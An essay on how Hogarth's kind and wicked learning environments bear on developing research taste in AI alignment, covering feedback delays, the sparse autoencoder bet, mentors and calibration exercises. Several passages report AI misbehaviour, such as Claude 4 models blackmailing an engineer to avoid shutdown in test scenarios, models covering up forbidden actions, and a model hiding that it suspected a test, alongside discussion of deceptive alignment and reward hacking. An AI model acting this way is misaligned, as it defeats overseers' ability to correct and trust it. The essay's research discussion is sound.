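# Kind and wicked learning environments and the development of research taste in AI alignment

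## When does experience produce good judgment?

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the set of conditions under which a person gains experience. In a kind learning environment, people learn lessons that still hold when they use them. In a wicked one, people can learn the wrong lesson and grow surer of it with practice. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the distinction in *Educating Intuition* (2001), using a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century.

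*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) describes a physician known for spotting typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed the disease showed on the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before predicting who would fall ill, and he was invariably right. But he did not wash his hands, so he carried the infection from one mouth to the next and gave typhoid to the patients he picked out. Each new case gave him another reason to trust his method. He never saw what happened to patients he suspected but had not touched, a comparison that would have exposed his mistake.

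Whether to trust experience is also an open question for research taste, the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, from choosing a problem to choosing the next experiment. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, some of these decisions get feedback much sooner than others. Tactical taste is judgment about experiments and how to interpret their results. For example, a researcher may have to decide whether an odd bump in a plot of a language model's internal activity is a finding or an artefact, and a follow-up experiment will often answer that within days. Strategic taste is judgment about which problems and directions to pursue. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering them towards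 work that it can test on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. Feedback on a choice like that takes months or years, or never comes. Some researchers use "taste" only for strategic judgment. Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), for example, defined it as roughly the ability to choose good problems.

### Learning setting and target setting

Hogarth's 2001 definition was based on feedback. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects outcomes to the judgments that led to them. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) explains why feedback matters so much for intuition. People acquire many of their intuitive responses without trying to learn, so the quality of an intuition depends heavily on where they acquired it. People also create some of their own feedback. If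 you smile at an acquaintance who smiles back, you conclude that they like you. If you had kept a straight face, they might have done the same, and you might have concluded that they liked you less. People also usually don't find out what would have happened if they had acted differently.

In 2015 Hogarth and his co-authors defined the idea more precisely. A statistician who estimates an average from a sample normally assumes the sample was drawn at random from the population of interest. People making judgments have no such guarantee, because they gather information in a learning setting (L) and use it in a target setting (T) that may differ. In the running example, a personnel manager has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their job performance and now uses the test to choose among new applicants. They distinguish six ways the two settings can relate, labelled A to F, and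 class A and B as kind and the rest as wicked.

| Case | How the settings relate | The personnel manager's situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | L and T match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B | L and T match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C | L is only a part of T | The firm hires nobody who scores below 10, so the manager never sees how low scorers would perform |
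| D | T is only a part of L | The local university has lowered its admission standards and highly qualified candidates no longer apply, but the manager does not know this |
| E | L and T overlap, and the differences are systematic | The people hired for their high scores get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which inflates their performance |
| F | L and T have nothing in common | The manager judges applicants by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

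The manager's data in Case C are accurate but stop at a score of 10, so they don't show whether people who scored lower would have failed or done just as well. Survivorship bias works this way. People who learn only from businesses that are still trading don't see the entrepreneurs who failed, so they overestimate a new business's chances. In the related "hot stove" effect, a manager abandons a new process after a bad first result and so never collects the evidence that might have changed the manager's mind.

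Case D is the reverse. The manager remembers a wider range of candidates than the firm can now attract, and still expects recruits as good as the earlier ones. In Case E the manager sees high scorers do well and credits the test, when some of the credit belongs to the mentors. This case includes self-fulfilling prophecies, such as that of the typhoid physician, whose own hands caused the outcome he took as confirmation. Case E also covers a manager who has the problems of C and D at once. In Case F the manager has been attending to the wrong thing.

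Hogarth and colleagues classify environments by the cause of the mismatch, so Case B counts as kind even though a manager with a noisy test will often be wrong. They concede that with enough noise, predictions in Case B can be worse than in a wicked environment such as Case C. The cause matters because experience averages out random error but not a constant bias. Suppose the manager wants to know how well high scorers perform on average, and each person's measured performance differs from the true level by an independent random error of about σ points. After *n* hires, the manager's average will be off by roughly σ/√*n*. If σ is 10, that means 10 points after one hire and 1 point after a hundred. But if mentoring adds 5 points to everyone the firm hires, the average settles on a figure 5 points too high, and further hires only make the manager more certain of it.

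Change over time usually makes an environment wicked (most likely Case E), unless people can learn to predict the change from past experience, as they do with the seasons.

People tend to assume that the setting in which they learn matches the one in which they apply what they learned. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that they do so because the assumption takes little thought, a rough answer is often good enough, and even someone who knows that observations are missing may have no clear way to correct for them. They propose building kind environments deliberately, for example through the simulated experience that Hogarth and Soyer designed.

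### Is there anything to learn?

Learning in a setting that matches the one where judgment will be used helps little if outcomes in both are close to unpredictable. Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the successes of firefighters and other experts, spent several years trying to work out when professional intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their 2009 paper, sets out two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning that the cues a person can observe are stably related to what happens next. The person must also have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Outcomes can be uncertain even in a high-validity environment such as poker, where good bets improve a player's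 chances even though many of them lose.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care show how experience can produce good judgment. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers identified the cues they were using by asking them about specific incidents. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses could learn the cues because infections produced early signs and they had seen enough sick infants to recognize them.

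Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of experts who forecast political and economic events as a case where experience failed to produce good judgment. The experts were highly educated and experienced, but their long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that large historical developments are too complex to forecast far ahead, so no amount of practice would have helped.

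Even in a field with valid cues, a person can also lack the opportunity to learn them. Hogarth describes emergency room physicians in a passage from *Educating Intuition*, quoted in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*. Medicine has plenty of valid cues, but these physicians rarely find out how their treatment turned out, because the patients go home to their own doctors or move to another ward. Commoncog, a publication about business expertise, concludes that wickedness is a property of the conditions in which someone learns, not of the field itself. A hospital could make its emergency room a kinder learning environment by telling the physicians how their patients fared.

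Kahneman and Klein distinguish low-validity environments from wicked ones. Where validity is close to zero, as they think it is for picking individual stocks, people learn almost nothing from experience, and those who succeed are mainly lucky. Hogarth's wicked environments do have regularities to observe, but these are misleading. This matters when deciding whether to trust a veteran, whose intuition may be no better than a beginner's in the first kind of environment and may be worse in the second.

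A veteran's confidence does not show whether their judgment is good. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and after each interview he felt sure he knew how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments barely predicted performance, yet he still felt just as sure. He and Klein conclude that people cannot tell a skilled intuition from a faulty one by how it feels. Confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is, so weak but redundant evidence can make people very sure. They recommend judging an intuition by the validity of the environment and the person's history of learning in it.

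One explanation Kahneman and Klein give for overconfidence is that most professionals have fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some of their tasks and little or none in others that look similar. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but have no skill at judging whether its stock is underpriced. Kahneman suspects that such people gain confidence from short-term tasks, where feedback is ample, and carry it over to long-term judgments, where feedback is late and ambiguous. A researcher with a long run of well-chosen experiments could make the same mistake about research directions. Klein is less worried, because the weather forecasters and engineers he has in mind usually refuse to give opinions outside their competence. But those professions also have clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

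### Four kinds of poor feedback

The journalist David Epstein brought Hogarth's terms to a wide readership in *Range* (2019), his defence of generalists. Epstein argues that early specialisation helps in kind environments, such as chess and golf, but can backfire in wicked ones, which he thinks are far more common. His definition of "wicked" is broader than Hogarth's. In a Tes interview, *The problem of 'wicked' learning environments* (2020), he listed unclear goals and rules, rules that change, patterns that may not repeat, and feedback that "may be delayed or inaccurate". Hogarth had already defined kind environments by timely and accurate feedback. Epstein added the emphasis on tasks that are messy or new.

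Epstein judges a learning environment partly by whether its patterns repeat, which changes which activities count as wicked. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the more dynamic sports are "more wicked" in Hogarth's sense, because patterns do not repeat and players must improvise at speed. Yet Hogarth's own examples of people with a kind learning structure include the professional tennis player, according to the checklist that Commoncog reproduces from his book. No two rallies are alike, but the player sees at once where the ball lands. The distinction between kind and wicked environments is also not enough to establish Epstein's case for generalists. In its critical summary of his book *Range*, Commoncog says he runs several separate questions together, including whether breadth makes people better at critical thinking. Marc Brooker, in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, recommends the book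 but thinks that, like all popular science, it extrapolates well beyond the research. Hogarth's "wicked" describes the experience from which someone learns, but it can be confused with the "wicked problems" of the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, which are social problems with no agreed formulation and no definitive test of a solution.

"Delayed or inaccurate" feedback covers several problems that call for different responses. One is feedback that is correct but slow. Someone who waits three years for each verdict before making the next decision will get ten verdicts in a thirty-year career, and may misremember the reasoning behind each decision by the time its verdict arrives. Writing down the reasoning at the time helps with memory but does not increase the number of verdicts. In the 2015 framework, delay alone does not make an environment wicked, because late information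 may still match the target setting.

Feedback is sparse when learners never find out whether most of their judgments were right, as in the emergency room. If the feedback is missing at random, the learner has a small sample and improves slowly. If it is missing for a reason, as it is for the applicants the personnel manager turned away, the sample is also skewed, and the learner is in Case C.

The errors in noisy feedback have no consistent direction, so the sensible response is to gather more cases and put less weight on any one of them, as a poker player does after losing a hand on a good bet.

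Misleading feedback is wrong in a consistent direction, so making it faster, more plentiful or less noisy doesn't correct it. The typhoid physician got feedback reasonably soon, on patient after patient, with almost no noise. With quicker results and more wards to visit, he would have become more certain of his method and infected more people.

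## Does alignment research give the feedback that taste needs?

In 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind compared learning taste to training a neural network. A new researcher starts with poor intuitions and improves them with data, and each decision provides data only when its result is known. That usually takes minutes to days for tactical decisions, but can take months or years for strategic ones, whose results are also noisy. Nanda therefore expected strategic taste to develop more slowly than tactical taste, and told beginners not to blame themselves for the gap.

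An invented example gives a sense of its size. Suppose a researcher's projects succeed 60% of the time, when picking at random would give 50%. How many projects would it take to tell this skill from luck? With a one-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects real skill 80% of the time, the number of independent trials is roughly

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 150

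where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two rates. At three projects a year, 150 trials take 50 years. At five checked predictions a week, they take about seven months. Greater skill shows sooner: a researcher with an 80% success rate would need only 15 to 20 projects, or five to seven years.

The real wait could be longer, because one person's projects often share assumptions and so are not independent. But the calculation is about testing a track record, and a researcher may learn faster than their track record can be tested. As Nanda points out, a researcher can learn from a project not only whether it succeeded, but also which part of the plan failed and why.

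### Where experience could teach the wrong lesson

Feedback in alignment research is scarce, a problem researchers usually discuss in terms of "feedback loops" without citing Hogarth. But several features of the field fit his cases and could make feedback misleading as well.

Missing data, as in Hogarth's Case C, is probably the most familiar problem. Researchers publish what worked and shelve much of what didn't, so someone who learns taste from papers sees few of the failures. The hot stove effect can cause a subtler version of this problem, in which researchers across a whole field drop an approach after poor early results, even though it might have succeeded with better tools or larger models.

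Success can also be partly self-fulfilling, as in Case E, where good mentors made the firm's test look better than it was. A popular direction attracts capable people and money, and the results they produce make the direction look well chosen. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time-equivalent staff work on reverse-engineering neural networks. An approach with two people would have to be far better to yield as many findings. Commercial interest can strengthen the effect. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the interpretability company Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of one Goodfire researcher.

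The largest mismatch is between the AI models researchers gain experience with now and the far more capable ones that much of their work is meant to make safe. If today's models are a fair but noisy sample of what will matter later, the environment is kind (Case B). If later models differ systematically from today's, the environment is Case E. If the dangerous properties appear only in later models, experience with current ones could be as useless as judging job applicants by their looks (Case F). Much of the disagreement about feedback in alignment is over which of these cases applies.

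### Are researchers guessing?

Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon and has run planning exercises with alignment researchers, accepts that researchers become at least decent at predicting which directions will work in their field, but he doubts that the skill transfers. Some alignment researchers have produced good experiments or interesting theory, but Arnold sees no direct evidence that this productivity will be relevant to superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human abilities. He thinks "we are guessing" about what makes for good taste in existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Theorists working on the hardest parts of the problem get little or no feedback. Experimenters get plenty, but Arnold warns that it may not apply to superintelligent systems and that much of it also rewards work that makes AI more capable.

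Nanda is more optimistic. He thinks taste is largely learned rather than innate, and says that recommendations based on his own intuition have a decent hit rate and that experienced researchers are often fantastic at this, though not flawless. He also thinks that getting better at one part of taste often improves the others, because they draw on the same concepts and knowledge. Kahneman would be most likely to disagree with him on this point, because he suspects that success at short-term tasks breeds unearned confidence in long-term judgments. Nanda also warns that researchers generally feel sure of their intuitions long before they should. His view is compatible with Arnold's if the hit rate refers to projects on current models, where a researcher can eventually see what worked.

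In most fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if this process works for alignment, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk should mostly study how it could fail. One way is for problems to go unseen, as when a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, and the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. Wentworth thinks that training AI on human approval has the same effect, because it favours whatever mistakes people systematically overlook.

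Other problems escape notice because people don't know what to look for, or because the harm takes too long to appear. A test of leaded petrol would have had to run for decades, at large scale, to reveal the damage. Wentworth added in a December 2024 essay that the field drifts towards questions where progress is easy and away from those he considers essential. If he is right, a researcher who learns from the field's successes will acquire a taste for tractable problems, whether or not they matter.

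Wentworth's argument is about where to look for danger, and it doesn't settle how much of alignment is like leaded petrol. It also assumes that people will iterate wherever iteration could work, but companies in a hurry may not.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, defended the value of experiments in a December 2022 exchange with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected methods that work in the lab to break once AI systems act in the real world. A system might, for example, start keeping notes on the internet, out of reach of tools that inspect only its internal workings. Christiano asked why such a change should coincide with a catastrophe. If AI systems often change how they represent information, researchers can study these changes in weaker systems first.

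Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and measure whether their fixes worked. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only so it can pursue other aims later. If that turned out to be a real problem, he thought researchers would have a better than even chance of studying it in advance. He also pointed out that researchers can test many approaches early. If a plan depends on understanding a model's internals, for instance, they can check whether they understand the internals of a model that is not yet dangerous.

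Alfour replied that the changes could come before catastrophe and still leave too little time for study. Christiano also said that lab results could be misleading, because training that relies on human evaluators might prevent failures up to human level and stop working only beyond it. Christiano's case is convincing for failures someone has already thought of, but less so for the kind Wentworth has in mind, where nobody asks the right question.

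Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wishes that AI safety were like car safety, where a crash test gives a good idea of what would happen in a real crash. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) gives four reasons why AI safety may not be so easy to test. An AI system may learn to hide bad behaviour. It may behave well while people are in control and change once it has power. Researchers may have only systems that are too limited to show the behaviour they want to study. And systems far beyond human ability may be so unfamiliar that it is hard to prepare for them.

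Karnofsky expected the lab-mice problem to be temporary, and current models already show many of the failures that researchers once had to imagine. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Researchers can also study a version of the Armstrong problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. When they used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not say so. This makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, but it also shows that researchers can sometimes catch the problem.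 The King Lear problem remains, because no AI system has yet held the kind of power that would really test its behaviour.

### The bet on sparse autoencoders

The history of sparse autoencoders shows what feedback on a strategic choice can look like over several years. Early studies of image models found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that when a network has too few neurons for all its concepts, unrelated concepts share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these concepts. It rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and researchers hope that each feature has a single, understandable meaning. Many hoped that such tools would eventually let them understand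 most of what happens inside a model.

Researchers got quick feedback on each new autoencoder. They replaced the activity in one layer of a language model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A common score compared this increase in error with the increase from deleting the activity. Suppose the model's prediction error is normally 2, rises to 10 after deletion, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2), or 95%, of the lost performance.

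A small rise in error can be a large step backwards for a good model, even when the score sounds excellent. Lucius Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, agreed that the usual score was misleadingly high. Nanda replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality, though he guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. The score gave researchers fast and plentiful feedback, but that feedback was misleading rather than noisy.

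Tests closer to practical use gave mixed results. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden goal and had several teams compete to find it. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most teams succeeded and that one with a sparse autoencoder won by a wide margin. But his team also compared autoencoders with probes, which use simple statistics to check a model's activity for one piece of information, such as whether a request is harmful. The team published negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks, and Nanda became "a big convert to probes". Four or five years after entering the field, he concluded that trying to fully understand a model had not worked out very well, though he still thought it had been worth trying. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with seven colleagues, announced the team's change of direction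 and called on other researchers to make the same change.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had moved from trying to explain networks completely, which had proved difficult, to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But a June 2026 post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* had still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool.

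Two leading teams therefore did learn something from a strategic bet, after several years, but what they should have learned is still disputed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that ordinary design improvements, with no change to the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The next month Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reported that a language model's own neurons could steer its behaviour about as well as trained tools. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

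If Cammarata's working hypothesis is right, the field gave up on individual neurons too early, and for years few people collected the evidence that would have shown the mistake. A researcher could conclude from this episode that ambitious interpretability was a poor bet, or that it was worth pursuing but relied on the wrong tool. No one yet knows whether either approach would help with much more capable systems.

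### Training close to the test

Anthropic got faster feedback when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in ethical dilemmas. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious remedy. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the model did not misbehave. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers also reasoned about ethics and values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

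Judging by the test, they had almost solved the problem. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Like Wentworth's executive watching the dashboard improve, a team with only the original test would have had good reason to continue the training.

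The method that worked best used training data that looked less relevant. In these conversations the user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did better on the audits, which corrected a misleading signal within a single project.

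Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing examples of a bad behaviour from the training data is often a surprisingly poor way to stop a model from learning it. This is another case where experiments overturned a plausible intuition. For blackmail, having a different model write the answers to a small set of prompts removed the behaviour, but dropping those prompts did not. Both projects support Christiano's view that researchers can learn a good deal from failures in current models.

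Yet an audit is also proxy feedback, a signal researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker or easier to get. Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their evaluations miss, and they do not know how well their methods will work on more capable models. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

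### Which decisions get usable feedback?

Alignment research is a kind environment for some decisions and possibly a wicked one for others. Tactical decisions mostly get kind feedback. The results of a follow-up experiment can be noisy, but they come quickly and usually bear on the question the researcher asked. The autoencoder score is a reminder to check occasionally that a convenient measurement still tracks what it is supposed to measure.

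Researchers also get good feedback when they choose how to fix a known failure in current models, provided they keep some tests separate from the training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten such failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The researchers had at most eight hours, which is not long to show good taste. Still, taste may matter less when scores are quick and objective, because an agent can try many ideas. Yueh-Han and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks exist for them, which is not true of harder problems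 such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Feedback on a research agenda is slower. A researcher who made one bet at a time, each lasting 6 to 18 months, would see the results of about 7 to 20 in a decade. That is too few to tell modest skill from luck, but it could expose a badly mistaken approach if the researcher said in advance what would count as failure.

Some agendas succeed only if they help make far more capable systems safe, and nobody has yet seen whether they do. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. On that view, even a long run of successes with current models would not show that a researcher had chosen the right agenda. Researchers can have better or worse arguments for their choice of agenda, but their experience so far cannot show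 whose judgment to trust.

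## How can researchers get faster feedback on their judgment?

Hogarth's remedy for a wicked environment was to build a kind one. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, tried this with probability problems that people often get wrong. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another with nothing behind it and offers a swap. Most people think swapping makes no difference, but it wins two times out of three. Explanations often fail to convince people, but they can play the game a few hundred times on a computer and count how often swapping wins.

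In the first experiment, participants with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known problems with and without simulated outcomes, which appeared one at a time. According to an earlier version of the paper, Hogarth and Soyer's *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (2010), this design allowed comparisons both between people and between one person's answers under the two conditions. In the second experiment, participants had to interpret a regression analysis, which estimates how one quantity depends on others, and use it to make investment decisions. In both experiments, even people with little grasp of statistics drew accurate conclusions after seeing simulated outcomes, and many preferred to learn that way.

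Hogarth and Soyer (2015) write in *Communicating forecasts* that people estimate frequencies well when feedback is plentiful and unbiased. A simulator can supply both, but only if its designer knows the rules that produce the outcomes. Researchers who practiced on a simulator with the wrong rules would quickly learn the wrong lessons. The Monty Hall game is easy to program because its rules are known, but nobody can program a simulator that shows which research agenda would make a far more capable AI system safe.

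Even accurate experience is a poor guide to rare events. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the odds take the certain loss, while most who learn them by sampling take the gamble. *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff, 2024) uses a stock with a 2% chance in each period of losing about 70% of its value. Someone who invests for 20 periods has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing a crash. Safety researchers who learn mainly from experiments have the same problem with rare but severe failures.

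In four studies with 3,804 participants, Lejarraga and colleagues also found that neither a simulator nor any of three other ways of conveying risk changed how much people invested or how they perceived the risk, even for an ordinary stock with no rare crash. The benefits of simulation that Hogarth and Soyer found may not extend far beyond problems like the ones they studied.

Alignment researchers cannot simulate the outcome they care about, so they practise on partial substitutes.

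| Method | Signal | Typical wait | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mentor rates ideas | An expert's opinion | Minutes to days | Whether the mentor is right |
| Other people try the idea | A real result | Months or years | Ideas nobody tries and failures nobody publishes |
| Forecasts before experiments | Whether the forecast came true | Hours to days | Whether the experiment was worth running |
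| Practice puzzles | The correct answer | Minutes to hours | Whether the skill transfers to research |
| Proxy tasks | A score on a measurable task | Days to weeks | Whether the score tracks the real goal |
| Planted flaws | Whether investigators found the flaw | Days | Whether natural flaws resemble planted ones |

### Borrowed judgment

Asking a mentor takes the least effort of these methods. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah suggests writing down a list of research ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing any they still disagree about after some reflection. A rating is less informative than testing the idea, but Olah's exercises aim to give researchers orders of magnitude more feedback. If a mentor rates 50 ideas in an afternoon, the researcher gets as many verdicts as three projects a year would provide in almost 17 years.

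Nanda advises junior researchers to predict their mentor's answer before asking a question. For example, a researcher who is unsure whether to run experiment A or B first guesses what the mentor will say and why. If the guess is wrong, they try to find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they did not, then restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words to check that they understand it.

Nanda compares a mentor's answers to supervised data, and learning from one's own projects to slow reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a model gets the correct answer to each training example, whereas in reinforcement learning it gets a score after a series of actions, without being told which actions earned it. Similarly, a researcher whose project fails after six months may not know whether the idea, the execution or bad luck was to blame. A mentor might have pointed out on the first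 day that the experiment had no proper comparison.

However, a model trained on someone's labels also learns that person's mistakes. A researcher who can predict a mentor's ratings perfectly has acquired the mentor's taste, good or bad. Asking the mentor for more ratings will average out occasional careless answers, but it won't correct mistakes the mentor makes consistently.

Some researchers distrust mentors for this reason. *Research Taste Exercises* reproduces a reply in which the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy wrote that he made most of his errors when he listened to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work started with ideas people had called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose mentors rightly discouraged them have no such story to tell. He also suspected that many PhD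 students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

Several of Olah's other exercises expose researchers to a wider range of opinion. This helps because a researcher's advisor and collaborators strongly influence their taste, and may all share the same fault. Olah suggests interviewing researchers about why they work on their problems, reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored, and stating the strongest version of a rival school's view.

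Watching other people try your ideas gives you results instead of opinions. Olah thinks a researcher who puts effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so other groups will probably test some of the rest. Seeing someone else publish your idea can be painful, but you get feedback without running the experiment yourself. The feedback is most useful if you wrote down what you expected, because it is easy to believe afterwards that you knew all along. The sample is skewed, since other groups choose the ideas that look promising to them and publish mostly the ones that worked.

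### Checked predictions

Researchers can learn more from their experiments by writing down what they expect before running them. Nanda recommends this, along with keeping a research log and asking afterwards whether a success or failure came from luck, execution or judgment. To get results quickly, he advises newcomers to interpretability to spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He then recommends sprints of one or two weeks, holding a post-mortem after each and switching projects unless the last one went very well.

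Reading papers allows even quicker practice. A reader can stop after the introduction, guess the methods and results, and check those guesses within minutes. But Nanda warns beginners not to assume that researchers had a good reason for everything in their papers.

A prediction is easier to check if it comes with a probability. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

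Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a researcher gives each of ten experiments an 80% chance of working, and eight of them work. Each success contributes 0.04 and each failure 0.64, so the score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. If the researcher had said 95% each time, the same results would have scored 0.18, because the two failures would have contributed 0.90 each. If only five experiments had worked, the 80% forecasts would have scored 0.34, which is worse than saying 50% throughout.

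The researcher who scored 0.16 was well calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happened 80% of the time, but could not tell which experiments would work. A colleague who gave 90% to the eight that worked and 20% to the two that failed would have scored 0.016, and would be much more useful to a team deciding which experiments to run. These scores are comparable only because both people forecast the same experiments, since anyone can get a good score by forecasting only obvious results.

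A score also shows little about what went wrong. One commenter on Arnold's essay *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) rates feedback by its speed, noise and richness, and points out that a forecast returns only a few bits of information. Forecasters who write out their reasoning get richer feedback, because they can see which step failed.

Calibration in one area may not carry over to another. Arnold became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill did not transfer very well to questions he cared about. He suspects that most researchers never put their research plans into a form they could bet on.

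The machine-learning researcher Preetum Nakkiran makes a similar suggestion in another reply in *Research Taste Exercises*. Before committing a month or more to a project, he writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what he expects to find, and then asks for feedback. The project will test his prediction about the findings, but it may not test whether the answer is valuable, so a researcher could predict the results of many experiments correctly without choosing any that were important.

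### Practice problems

Someone solving a puzzle can check their answer as soon as they commit to it. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, Arnold proposed building training around this quick feedback. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a collection of puzzles that need little formal physics, and set up three nested loops. In the innermost loop, he worked on a puzzle until he was 95% confident, checked the answer and asked how he could have solved it better. In the middle loop, he checked whether he was getting better at the puzzles, and in the outermost, whether he was getting better at his job. His goal was to improve at his job, but progress there is slow and hard to judge, so he also worked backwards from it, asking people which skills they lacked at work and what exercises might build them.

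Arnold's larger ambition is to train research taste in unfamiliar fields, and he sketched an experiment to test whether this can work. A large group would spend a few months on hard problems from several very different fields, in random order, and record whether they expected their current approach to succeed. If the training builds a general skill, people who reach a problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who get it early. Arnold had tried his basic method for only a couple of weeks when he proposed this, and he later wrote that he had no result that clearly showed it helped.

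Arnold did get a striking result from a different exercise, which used the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Players normally learn how a level works by moving things around. He instead asked people to write a complete plan before making any moves, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt.

Three junior alignment researchers did this in separate sessions. Each studied a level and decided it was impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They gave that assumption about a 70% chance of being true, tried a plan that relied on it, and failed. Each then did the same with a second and a third assumption, again at about 70%, though one researcher lowered a later estimate to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong.

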